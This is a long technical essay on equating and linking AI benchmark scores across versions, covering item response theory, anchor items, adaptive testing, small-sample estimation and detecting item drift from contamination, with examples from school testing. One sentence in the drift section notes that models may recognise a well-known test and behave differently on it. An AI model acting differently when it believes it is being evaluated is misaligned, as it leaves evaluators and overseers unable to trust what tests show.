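*Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited* (van der Linden, 2019) identifies an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof, although the theorem still follows from the fact that test scores come in whole steps. If the problem is relaxed, the result reverses, and any two tests of the same ability can be equated, whatever their reliability or length. Van der Linden also proposed conversions that vary with the test taker's ability. Moses objects that these probably break other requirements, because two people with the same score on the same form could receive different converted scores.

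Lord's argument rules out a perfect conversion, but the remaining error can be small. In Brennan's example, the departure from first-order equity is well under half a point, much less than the 1.4-point standard error from using ten reference models. Evaluators should worry more about whether the conversion would change with a different set of models.

### Yearly contests as test versions

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each year it has two papers of 15 questions, which AI evaluators often combine into a 30-question benchmark. AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 share a format, a length and a range of topics, but nobody has equated them for AI models. A rise from 80% on one year's contest to 85% on the next could therefore come from easier questions.

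The first difficulty is reliability. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the outcome depends heavily on which 30 questions the organisers chose. Running each model many times reduces the noise between attempts but doesn't add questions. Equating can correct for a contest that is harder overall, but not for one that happens to suit a particular model, such as a contest with little geometry for a model that is weak at geometry.

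Conditions also differ between years because a model trained in 2026 may have memorized some of the answers to the 2024 contest but has to work out the 2026 ones. An evaluator could avoid this by using only reference models from before the 2024 contest, but those models tend to be too weak to solve many of the questions.

Students' results do not solve the problem either. Even if each year's entrants were equally able, their average scores would show only how the difficulty had changed for students, and a question that is hard for students may be easy for a model.

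The last difficulty is that an AI evaluator may have only a handful of related models from which to estimate a conversion. An exam board can draw thousands of students from a group it has defined in advance. An AI evaluator might have twelve models from three developers. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and so have similar strengths. The twelve may therefore provide little more information about the conversion than three independent models would.

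For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulty using 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, chosen from across a public ranking with extra models at the top and bottom. Their estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. A wide range of ability also helps with linear equating, because if the reference models are nearly equal in ability, the two standard deviations mostly reflect chance.

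Leaving out one model will not reveal a quirk it shares with the same developer's other models, so a stricter check is to leave out all of that developer's models. Suppose the new model's score of 62 converts to 68 using one developer's models and to 73 using another's. Its gain over the withdrawn model is then either 2 points or 7, and the evaluator should report both.

Another check is whether the models stay in the same order. All the conversions described here preserve the order of scores, so none can change which of two models is ahead. The January revision of the Artificial Analysis index reversed the order of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, so either chance moved the scores or the two versions measure somewhat different things.

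Evaluators can come closer to true equating by drawing each version's questions at random from one large, secret bank. This method is one of the oldest. According to Moses, the developers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for US recruits in the First World War, assigned questions to forms at random, discarded forms that were too easy or too hard, and used scores from the others without conversion.

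*LLMEval-Fair* (2025), a long-running evaluation of language models, also draws a new set of questions for each run. It sets the score of a reference model, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, at 100 and reports other models' scores relative to it. In three trials of 1,000 questions each, GPT-4o's relative score was 88.1, 90.2 and 91.5, so relative scores can differ by a few points even between random sets of that size.

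### What weaker links allow

Most changes to AI benchmarks don't meet the requirements for equating, often because the evaluator made the new version harder on purpose. The scores can still be linked, but the link supports a weaker claim. The categories below follow Moses, with examples from AI.

| Type of link | Example in AI | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Equating | Two versions drawn at random from one bank | A converted 70 can be used as if the model had scored 70 on the old version |
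| Concordance, which aligns similar but distinct tests | Two coding benchmarks from different makers | A 62 on one has the same standing as a 70 on the other among these reference models |
| Vertical scaling, which joins tests of increasing difficulty | A benchmark and its harder successor | Ability rose, by an amount that depends partly on the scaling method |
| Prediction | Estimating the score on an expensive benchmark from a cheap one | A model like these would probably score about 70, within a stated error |

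The concordance between SAT and ACT scores, the set of tables that converts one to the other, differs between men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT total and only a quarter of the ACT total. Similarly, a conversion between two coding benchmarks could favour some families of models if one benchmark contains more debugging.

A guideline from educational testing is to build a concordance only when scores on the two tests correlate at 0.866 or more. At that level, knowing the score on one test halves the uncertainty about the other. Below it, predicting one score from the other is the better choice. AI evaluators can pass this threshold too easily, because if the reference models range from very small to very large, almost any two benchmarks will correlate strongly, since large models do better on both. Among the strongest models, whose scores are close together,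 the correlation may be much lower. Evaluators should therefore also calculate the correlation using only models that score close to the ones the claim is about.

When a benchmark becomes too easy and its makers write a harder one, comparing scores across the two usually requires vertical scaling. School tests for successive grades have the same problem, and the results have depended on the scaling method. On several scales from the 1980s, especially those built with item response theory, the spread of scores shrank in higher grades, as if weaker pupils were catching up with stronger ones. Scales built by other methods did not show this pattern. Moses reports that researchers never settled the cause, though they suspected early estimation methods and tests that measured more than one skill. An evaluator who finds that weaker models are catching up across a series of harder benchmarks should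 check whether the gap also narrows under a second scaling method.

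## Estimating ability and difficulty together

Equating uses total scores, so it needs whole test versions or at least a common block of anchors. Item response theory uses each model's result on each item to estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. Once an evaluator has estimated how hard the items are, they can give models different selections of those items and still measure ability on the same scale.

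When every model takes every item, the method's ability estimates closely track average scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, reports a correlation of about 0.986 between the two. The method is more useful when models take different items, for example because some cannot read images or the evaluator replaced half the test between rounds. *GIM* also omits missing answers or gives them less weight. Strong models with large reasoning budgets have more missing answers because they run into time limits. Treating missing answers this way is fair if they are unrelated to ability, but if a model runs out of time mainly on items it cannot solve, leaving them out overstates its ability.

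### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest IRT model, which the two-mix example already used, takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

logit P = θ − b

In the Rasch model, the logit of P, the chance of success, is θ − b, where θ is the AI model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1.5 has a logit of 1.3 on an item of difficulty 0.2, which is a 79% chance of success. To fit the Rasch model, software can start from rough guesses, estimate the abilities with the difficulties held fixed, re-estimate the difficulties with the abilities held fixed, and repeat until the estimates barely change.

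The two-parameter model adds discrimination, written a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

logit P = a(θ − b)

| Ability minus difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |

An item with low discrimination hardly separates strong models from weak ones, possibly because its answer key is wrong. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many such items were mislabelled.

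Under the Rasch model, a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. Under the two-parameter model, the factor grows with the item's discrimination, so a gain of 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1.28 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5, and by 2.72 on an item with a discrimination of 2. The Rasch model also counts all correct answers equally, so two AI models that each solve 60 of the same 100 items get the same ability estimate, whichever 60 they solved. The two-parameter model gives more weight to items with higher discrimination.

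*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows this effect on the government and politics questions in MMLU. It plots each AI model's ability against the average probability the model gave to the correct answers. Models derived from Mistral, an open-weight family, mostly fell in a separate band, because their abilities differed from those of other models with similar averages. Weighting each item in the average by its discrimination nearly merged the bands. The merging follows from the arithmetic of the fit, so it does not show that the families answer alike.

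Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement describes two approaches to this choice. The prescriptive approach, taken by the Rasch school, treats the equal-discrimination model as a requirement for good measurement and removes items that do not fit it. The descriptive approach uses whichever model fits the data. AI data usually fit the two-parameter model better. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both models to eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight.

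### Fixing the origin and the unit

Responses depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the evaluator has to choose where zero lies. The two-parameter model also leaves the unit open. If every ability and difficulty doubles and every discrimination halves, all the predicted responses stay the same. More generally, for any shift m and any positive stretch s, these new values fit exactly as well as the old ones:

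θ* = (θ − m)/s, b* = (b − m)/s, a* = s × a

A common solution is to give the AI models in the fit an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This convention hides progress when each round is fitted separately. Suppose every model in round 2 is one logit better than its predecessor in round 1. A separate fit of round 2 still puts the average at 0, and any repeated items look one logit easier. Subtracting abilities across separate fits therefore requires aligning their scales first.

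### Local independence and one dimension

Both statistical models assume local independence, which means that once we know an AI model's ability, its result on one item does not help predict its result on another. Five questions about the same document break this assumption, because a model that misreads the document may fail all five. If the five answers always agree, they contain no more evidence than one, but the fit counts them as five and understates the error by a factor of up to 2.2. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that local independence is more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. The evaluator can score each group of related questions as one item with partial credit.

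The other assumption is that a single ability explains a model's results on all the items. If a test mixes arithmetic and geometry, and some models are better at arithmetic while others are better at geometry, the estimated ability is a blend of the two. Adding more geometry in round 2 changes the blend, so a model that is good at geometry seems to have improved even if its abilities haven't changed.

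Topics can differ in difficulty without breaking the assumption of a single ability. In the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the median difficulty is 1.65 for engineering and about 0.10 for computer science. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) points out that one ability could still explain the results if models that do well in one field also do well in the others. A better check is to look at what the fit leaves unexplained. If models that beat their predicted result on one geometry item tend to beat it on other geometry items, geometry is partly a separate ability.

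### Putting two rounds on one scale

An evaluator can fit both rounds at once by putting all the results in one table, with blanks where a model did not take an item, and giving each anchor item a single difficulty for both rounds. This puts all the abilities on one scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used this method to fit all the periods together for models released between 2023 and 2026, then kept the item values fixed while estimating each model's ability on the harder items.

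The alternative is to fit each round separately and use the anchors to find a conversion from round 2's scale to round 1's:

ability on round 1's scale = A × (ability on round 2's scale) + B

Four common methods find A and B. Two of them compare characteristic curves, which show the chance of success on an item at each level of ability.

| Method | How it chooses A and B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
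| Mean difference | A is 1, and B is the anchors' mean difficulty in round 1 minus their mean in round 2 | Assumes that both fits use the same unit |
| Mean and spread | A is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in round 1 divided by that in round 2, and B makes the means match | A few badly estimated difficulties can distort the spread |
| Haebara | Brings each anchor's two curves as close together as possible | Needs usable estimates of discrimination |
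| Stocking and Lord | Brings the two curves for the expected total score on the anchors as close together as possible | Opposite changes in two anchors can cancel out |

Suppose that five anchors have these difficulties in the two separate fits:

| Anchor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
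| 5 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The anchors are unchanged but look easier because the models in round 2 are stronger on average and the fit set that average to zero. The evaluator therefore adds 0.7 to every ability from round 2. A new model at 1.1 moves to 1.8. The old model had 1.5 in round 1, so the gain is 0.3 logits. Without the adjustment, the new model would appear 0.4 logits worse. On an anchor of difficulty 0.2, the gain raises the chance of success from 79% to 83%. If the old model also ran in round 2, the evaluator can check that its ability there is about 0.8 before the adjustment.

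Matching the spread as well as the mean gives 1.79 for the new model, almost the same answer. But if the anchors' difficulties had been 20% more spread out in round 2 than in round 1, A would be 0.83, the new model would move to only 1.53, and the gain would nearly vanish. A matters this much because the new model's ability is 1.6 above the average anchor's difficulty. Including anchors with difficulties close to the strongest models' ability makes the result depend less on A.

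Curve methods help most when some anchors discriminate poorly. Suppose one anchor has a discrimination of 0.2 and a difficulty of 5 in round 1, and a discrimination of 0.15 and a difficulty of 7 in round 2. For models with abilities between −1 and 1, the anchor's two curves are never more than about 2 percentage points apart. But the difference of 2 in difficulty raises the average difficulty of five anchors by 0.4, which is more than the gain in the example.

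With few models, fitting both rounds together is usually better for the main result, because every model that tried an anchor helps estimate its difficulty. Separate fits are still worth running as a check, because they show which anchors' difficulties moved differently from the rest. A joint fit assigns each anchor one difficulty across both rounds, even if, for example, the anchor leaked into the new models' training data.

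### Item information and adaptive testing

An item's information measures how much one response to it narrows down a model's ability. In the two-parameter model, it is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Information adds across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. An item's information peaks when its difficulty equals the model's ability. The following figures are for items with a discrimination of 1 and known difficulty.

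| Chance of success | Information per item | Standard error from 100 items | Items needed to measure a gap between two models to within 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | about 360 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | about 990 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 | about 9,000 |

An evaluator would need about 25 times as many saturated items as well-matched ones to measure a gain with the same precision. Items with high discrimination are very informative about models whose ability is near the item's difficulty, but less informative about models whose ability is far from it. For example, when ability and difficulty differ by 2, an item with discrimination 2 provides less information than an item with discrimination 1.

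Adaptive testing chooses items to suit each model. For their version, Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. To test another model, the software gives it an item, updates its estimated ability, and picks the unused item that is most informative at that ability. A correct answer usually leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

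They tried it on 2,802 combinations of benchmarks and checkpoints saved during the training of six models. They measured validity by how far a checkpoint's rank differed between two benchmarks of the same capability, and also measured how much the results jumped between successive checkpoints. Lower is better on both measures.

| | Random items, share correct | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
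|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank distance, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 500 items, most of the improvement in rank distance comes from using ability instead of the share correct, while all the reduction in fluctuation comes from adaptive selection. Critics had argued that IRT made benchmark results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for earlier methods that used a fixed set of items, but found that adaptive selection reversed the effect. Adaptive tests of 100 MMLU items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 in random selections.

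Adaptive testing can delay saturation. Late in the training of OLMo2-7B, a small open model, its accuracy on a commonsense test stayed flat while its estimated ability kept rising. But the method cannot make up for a lack of hard items. Items that none of the 102 models solved all received the same maximum difficulty, so a slightly harder item could not be distinguished from a much harder one. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the item values with results from newer models. After each update, the evaluator has to align the new scale with the old one before comparing rounds.

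### Getting more from saturated items

Two models that solve the same item get the same score, even if their solutions differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tested whether those solutions show which model is stronger. It covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and compared each group of new models with reference models from the previous half-year. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to saturated items to predict the new models' ability on the remaining items.

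The best method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct solutions to the same item and picks the one it judges to be from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models of known ability show how large a difference in ability a given pattern of judgments indicates. The other methods used text features such as length, numerical representations of the text, or a separate score for each solution. None of them did significantly better than the baseline across the 16 new models from late 2025 and early 2026.

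| Mean squared error | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 overall, but the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it gave every new model the average ability of the reference models and so effectively assumed no progress. A baseline that extended the recent upward trend would be a tougher test. In coding and cybersecurity, the typical errors of about 0.4 and 0.5 are large compared with the differences between new models, since the eight from early 2026 span only about one unit in each field. The method can therefore show that a generation has improved, but it will often rank models of similar ability in the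 wrong order.

The method failed when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, the judges underestimated five of these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five, compared with 0.24 for three models without such reasoning. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37. The relationship between solutions and ability seen in earlier models did not hold for the reasoning models. Transcripts can therefore supplement unsaturated items, but an evaluator who relies on them alone could miss a large jump in ability.

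### Few models and many items

In a school assessment, thousands of pupils may answer a few dozen questions, whereas in an AI evaluation perhaps 30 models answer 10,000 items. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in ability shrank with the square root of the number of items, while the errors in difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of models. A large benchmark can therefore measure models precisely within a round but measure each item poorly, and the link between rounds depends on a few of those items.

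In the five-anchor example, suppose that 15 models try each anchor once in round 1, a different 15 do so in round 2, and all the models are close to the anchors in ability. Each difficulty then has a standard error of about 0.5 logits. The average shift of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.33, larger than the gain of 0.3. With 200 models in each round, the standard error of the average shift would be about 0.09. Running each round's 15 models ten times on each anchor would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts, but as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it would not add independent test takers. From ten attempts we can estimate how reliably one model solves an item, but we learn little about how other models would do.

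Jiang, Kwon and colleagues tested the methods under 18,000 simulated conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026). They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated responses with three common IRT models, and compared four estimation tools.

| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Estimates the items while averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities |
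| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many plausible sets of abilities and item values |
| Variational inference | Finds a simpler approximation to the full range of plausible values |
| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains a pair of linked neural networks to estimate abilities and item values |

The classical tools could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both problems are common in AI evaluation, where there are often few models and they cluster by size and generation. An evaluator with few models and many items may therefore have no tool that can both finish and rank the models correctly. Jiang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy use requires both enough models and diagnostic checks.

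Work with real models shows the same weakness. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried a two-parameter fit with 15 models. The fit did not converge, even with a penalty on extreme discriminations, and it produced abilities from −15.9 to 11.1. A fit with equal discriminations converged and kept the models' original ranking. The paper cites a traditional recommendation of at least 200 test takers for a stable two-parameter fit.

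Even 192 models may be too few to estimate discrimination reliably without further constraints. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half. This is partly because, when an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards more plausible values, raised the figure to 68%. Adaptive tests favour items with high estimated discrimination, so they can pick items whose estimates are high only by luck.

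Items that every model fails are also a problem, because they cannot yet help to compare rounds. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) ran 32 models on 500 coding and 500 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 43 coding problems and 30 mathematics problems on every run.

Related models make the effective sample smaller still. The archived leaderboard that Takayama and Shimizu used for their MMLU analysis has over 6,000 entries, many of them variants from the same few families. Their error formula assumes that entries are independent, which they warn may not hold for related models. Leaving out one developer's models at a time, as for equating, shows how much the result depends on a single family.

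With a few dozen models, I would not trust separate discriminations without strong priors.

The Rasch model is usually the safer choice at that size. Its assumption of equal discrimination is false for most benchmarks, but it has half as many item parameters to estimate as the two-parameter model. A stable approximation is more useful for comparing rounds than an unstable fit. The evaluator can then refit the data using the two-parameter model with priors and report whether the gain changes.

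Evaluators of open-weight models can also use the probability a model gives to each answer option, which contains more information than whether its answer was right or wrong. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, which started with 100 models with only right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with only right-or-wrong answers. But many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, and the two kinds of data are not interchangeable. For 22 models with both kinds of MMLU record, the right-or-wrong data tended to give higher ability estimates. Switching from probabilities to right-or-wrong scoring between rounds could therefore look like progress.

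### Neural and multidimensional versions

Neural estimators can handle large benchmarks and more complicated statistical models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PSN-IRT, the pseudo-Siamese method that Jiang and colleagues later tested. PSN-IRT estimates four values for each item: difficulty, discrimination, the success rate of very weak models, and the highest success rate that very strong models reach.

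However, each extra value takes more data to estimate, and a single best estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) adds a measure of uncertainty and averages each item's information over the plausible difficulties. Items chosen this way recovered the full benchmark's ranking better than items chosen from single estimates, particularly in selections of 100 or more. Approximate methods can still understate uncertainty. *Fitting Bayesian Item Response Theory Models Using Deep Learning* found in simulations that one such method, variational inference, was accurate with few dimensions but might understate uncertainty with more.

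Adding item parameters does not always improve the results either. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) compared the two-parameter model with a three-parameter version that allows for success by guessing. The three-parameter version did better on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but results on the other benchmarks were mixed. The paper also warns against reading the third parameter as a guessing rate, since a weak language model may succeed because it memorized the answer. If that parameter rises between rounds, the cause may be contamination.

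Multidimensional models give each AI model several abilities, so they can show that a new model improved at mathematics but not at coding. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) develops such a model for results from several domains. With two abilities, the formula becomes

logit P = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d

where d is larger for harder items. The evaluator now has to fix two origins and two units, and also the direction of the axes. One fit may describe models by mathematics and coding, and another by general ability and the difference between mathematics and coding, with the same predictions. To compare rounds, the evaluator has to rotate one set of axes to match the other, which takes more anchors than a single scale does.

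Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting a separate one-dimensional model to each benchmark worked better than using multidimensional models or a single ability across all six benchmarks. Separate fits are also easier to link between rounds, because each needs only one origin and one unit. However, they do not put mathematics and coding on a common scale, so a gain of 0.3 in one is not comparable with a gain of 0.3 in the other.

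## Finding items whose difficulty has changed

Every comparison through anchor items assumes that the anchors have not drifted, meaning that they have not become easier or harder for models of the same ability. Psychometricians treat drift as a case of differential item functioning (DIF), in which test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success on an item depending on their group. Here the groups are the models tested in each round.

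One drifted anchor can change the result a lot. In the five-anchor example, the anchors looked 0.7 logits easier in round 2 because the models were stronger, so the evaluator added 0.7 to the round 2 abilities and found a gain of 0.3. Now suppose that four anchors differ by exactly 0.7 and that the answer to the fifth has leaked into the new models' training data.

| Anchor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Difference | Distance from the mean difference |
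|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| 5 (leaked) | 1.4 | −0.8 | 2.2 | +1.2 |

The mean difference is now 1.0, which moves the new model from 1.1 to 2.1. The old model is at 1.5, so the gain doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 logits. An anchor that became harder would reduce the gain instead. If the fifth anchor had differed by −0.8, the mean difference would be 0.4 and the gain would be zero.

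### Why items drift

Contamination is the best-known cause of changes in item difficulty. A model that was trained on a question and its answer can answer it correctly without having the skill it tests. Developers may also train on material that resembles the test, such as thousands of contest problems in the same format. This makes every item of that type easier, but the skill has improved only to the extent that the training helps with other problems.

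New tools affect some items and not others. A code interpreter makes a long multiplication trivial but helps little with a question about a poem. Outdated facts in the answer key make items harder for models with more current knowledge. Correcting an answer key can make an item look much easier, because answers that were right before are now marked correct. Models may also recognise a well-known test and behave differently on it, which matters most for safety tests.

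### Score inflation in schools

Targeted training has a long history in schools, where researchers call its effect "score inflation". *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examines a large, poor urban district that pressured schools to raise test scores. The district used one commercial test until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents, where 0.1 is one month of schooling.

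| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 4.25 | | 3.83 |
| New test | | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Scores fell when the new test was introduced, partly because its norms were tougher, and then rose by six months. On the old test, which teachers no longer prepared pupils for, scores were four months lower than in 1986. After adjustment for the age of the norms, pupils in 1990 scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

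What the pupils learned seems to have been specific to the new test's content and style, but they had apparently not memorised particular questions. When Koretz and colleagues gave some of them a different form of the new test, the results were within a month of the district's own. The reading results were less clear. Scores on the old test also fell by four months, but scores on the new test barely rose after 1987, and the median school did about equally well on both in 1990.

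Other states showed similar gaps. In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP (Education Week, 2008). In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that scores can be inflated even on a test that matches the curriculum well if its content, format or scoring is predictable.

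Texas is the most useful case for AI evaluators because it linked each year's test to the next through unpublished anchor questions. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) found in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* that Texan fourth-graders had improved more in mathematics on NAEP than pupils nationally, but less than they had on the state test. Texan eighth-graders had not improved more on NAEP than pupils nationally. Leaked anchor questions are unlikely to explain the larger gains on the state test, since the state did not release them. But each year's questions closely resembled the previous year's in format and content, so practising on old questions would also have helped pupils answer the anchor questions, and the equating would have counted that help as ability. Keeping anchor questions secret therefore protects an AI benchmark against memorised answers but not against training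 on the same kind of question.

Some of the gap between two tests may reflect real learning that only one of them covers. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) estimated that state test trends since 2009 exceeded NAEP trends by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. They list teaching to the test and cheating as possible causes, but also differences in what the tests measure. The two sets of trends were positively correlated, so the state scores still contained information about real progress.

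*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compared models' results on clean questions with their results under noisy conditions. Noise should not help a model that works out its answers, but many models scored higher under noise, by very different amounts. Models with the same benchmark score may therefore deserve different levels of trust.

Score inflation can leave a pattern in item results. According to a project summary from the Institute of Education Sciences, the US Education Department's research agency, coaching on predictable features of a test should produce unusually large gains on the items with those features.

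### Checking the anchors against each other

The simplest check is to plot each anchor's difficulty in round 2 against its difficulty in round 1. Sound anchors lie close to a straight line. In the example, four anchors lie on a line and the leaked one lies 1.5 logits below it, having dropped from hardest in round 1 to third hardest in round 2. If several points lie off the line together, the evaluator should look for something they share, such as a topic or a source.

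An ordinary z-score, which divides an anchor's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, is a poor test with so few anchors. The leaked anchor pulls the mean towards itself and raises the standard deviation. Among five values, no z-score can exceed 1.79, so a rule that flags anything beyond two standard deviations would never flag an anchor.

Robust statistics avoid this problem by using the median. The median difference in the example is still 0.7, and using it as the shift gives the correct gain of 0.3. To judge whether an anchor is an outlier, the evaluator can compute a robust score, which is the anchor's distance from the median divided by 1.48 times the median distance. If the four sound anchors had differed by 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, as real anchors might, the leaked one would have a robust score above 9.

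With few models, though, the difficulty estimates are too uncertain for any of these checks to work well. If 15 models try each anchor once in each round, the difference between an anchor's two difficulty estimates has a standard error of at least 0.7 logits. The leaked anchor's excess of 1.5 is only about two standard errors, which could easily be chance when the evaluator checks several anchors. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) gives an example from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. The median question had 48 responses spread over ten periods, and its share of correct answers would have had to jump from 50% to 92% between two periods for the change to be detected.

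Other tests for differential item functioning (DIF) compare old and new models of similar ability without first estimating item difficulties. The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts the models into bands by their scores on other items. Within each band, it calculates the ratio between the new and old models' odds of success on the suspect item, and it then combines these ratios across bands.

| Score on the other items | Old models that solved it | New models that solved it | Ratio of odds, new to old |
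|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 4.5 |
| High | 5 of 10 | 18 of 22 | 4.5 |
| All models together | 10 of 30 | 24 of 32 | 6.0 |

The ratio of 6 for all models together is too high because more of the new models are strong. At equal scores the ratio is 4.5, so the item has become about 1.5 logits easier for new models, with a standard error of about 0.6.

Logistic regression can also show whether the change depends on ability. The evaluator fits

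logit P = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

where S is the model's score on the other items and G is 1 for new models and 0 for old ones. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item has become easier or harder by the same number of logits for everyone. If β₃ also differs from zero, the change varies with ability. A leaked answer may help weak models most, because strong ones could often solve the item anyway.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that both tests are only as good as the score used for matching. If other items have leaked, the new models' matching scores are too high. The tests then compare the new models with old models that are more able, and the leak on the suspect item looks smaller than it is.

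Different methods can give different results about which items to trust. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) chose anchors for a multilingual safety test with an IRT-based DIF statistic, then checked them with the logistic and Mantel–Haenszel methods. Across nearly 160 items, the IRT-based ranking correlated at 0.36 with the logistic ranking and 0.24 with the Mantel–Haenszel ranking. The paper presents this as support for its anchors, but with correlations that low, the methods could still give different results for many individual items.

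When an anchor's difficulty seems to have changed, the evaluator removes it, recalculates the shift and checks the remaining anchors again. Psychometricians call this purification. In the example, the evaluator removes the leaked anchor on the first pass and finds nothing wrong with the other four on the second. Removing one anchor at a time is safer, because on the first pass the sound anchors are also 0.3 logits from the mean, and a rule that removed every anchor more than 0.25 logits away would remove all five.

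An anchor's difficulty can also seem to have changed because it was poorly estimated. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses only anchors whose estimates have settled in both periods. It then calculates the conversion between periods separately for each of many plausible sets of item values, so the final comparison reflects the uncertainty in the anchors' estimates.

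### When most anchors drift together

All of these checks look for anchors that differ from the rest, so they mislead when most anchors have drifted. Suppose three of the five have leaked. The differences are then 0.7, 0.7, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.2, with a median of 2.2, and the two sound anchors look 1.5 logits too hard. The true gain is 0.3 logits. Keeping all five anchors would give a measured gain of 1.2, but removing the two sound ones would raise it to 1.8. If all five had leaked equally, the checks would flag none of them and the measured gain would again be 1.8.

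Wallin and Huang show that we can tell from responses that two items have changed in difficulty relative to each other, but not which of them changed. This is the identification problem again. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) illustrates it with 13 exam questions that two groups of students took in back-to-back sessions. With one question as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. Choosing another anchor moved all the differences up or down together and so changed which ones looked large.

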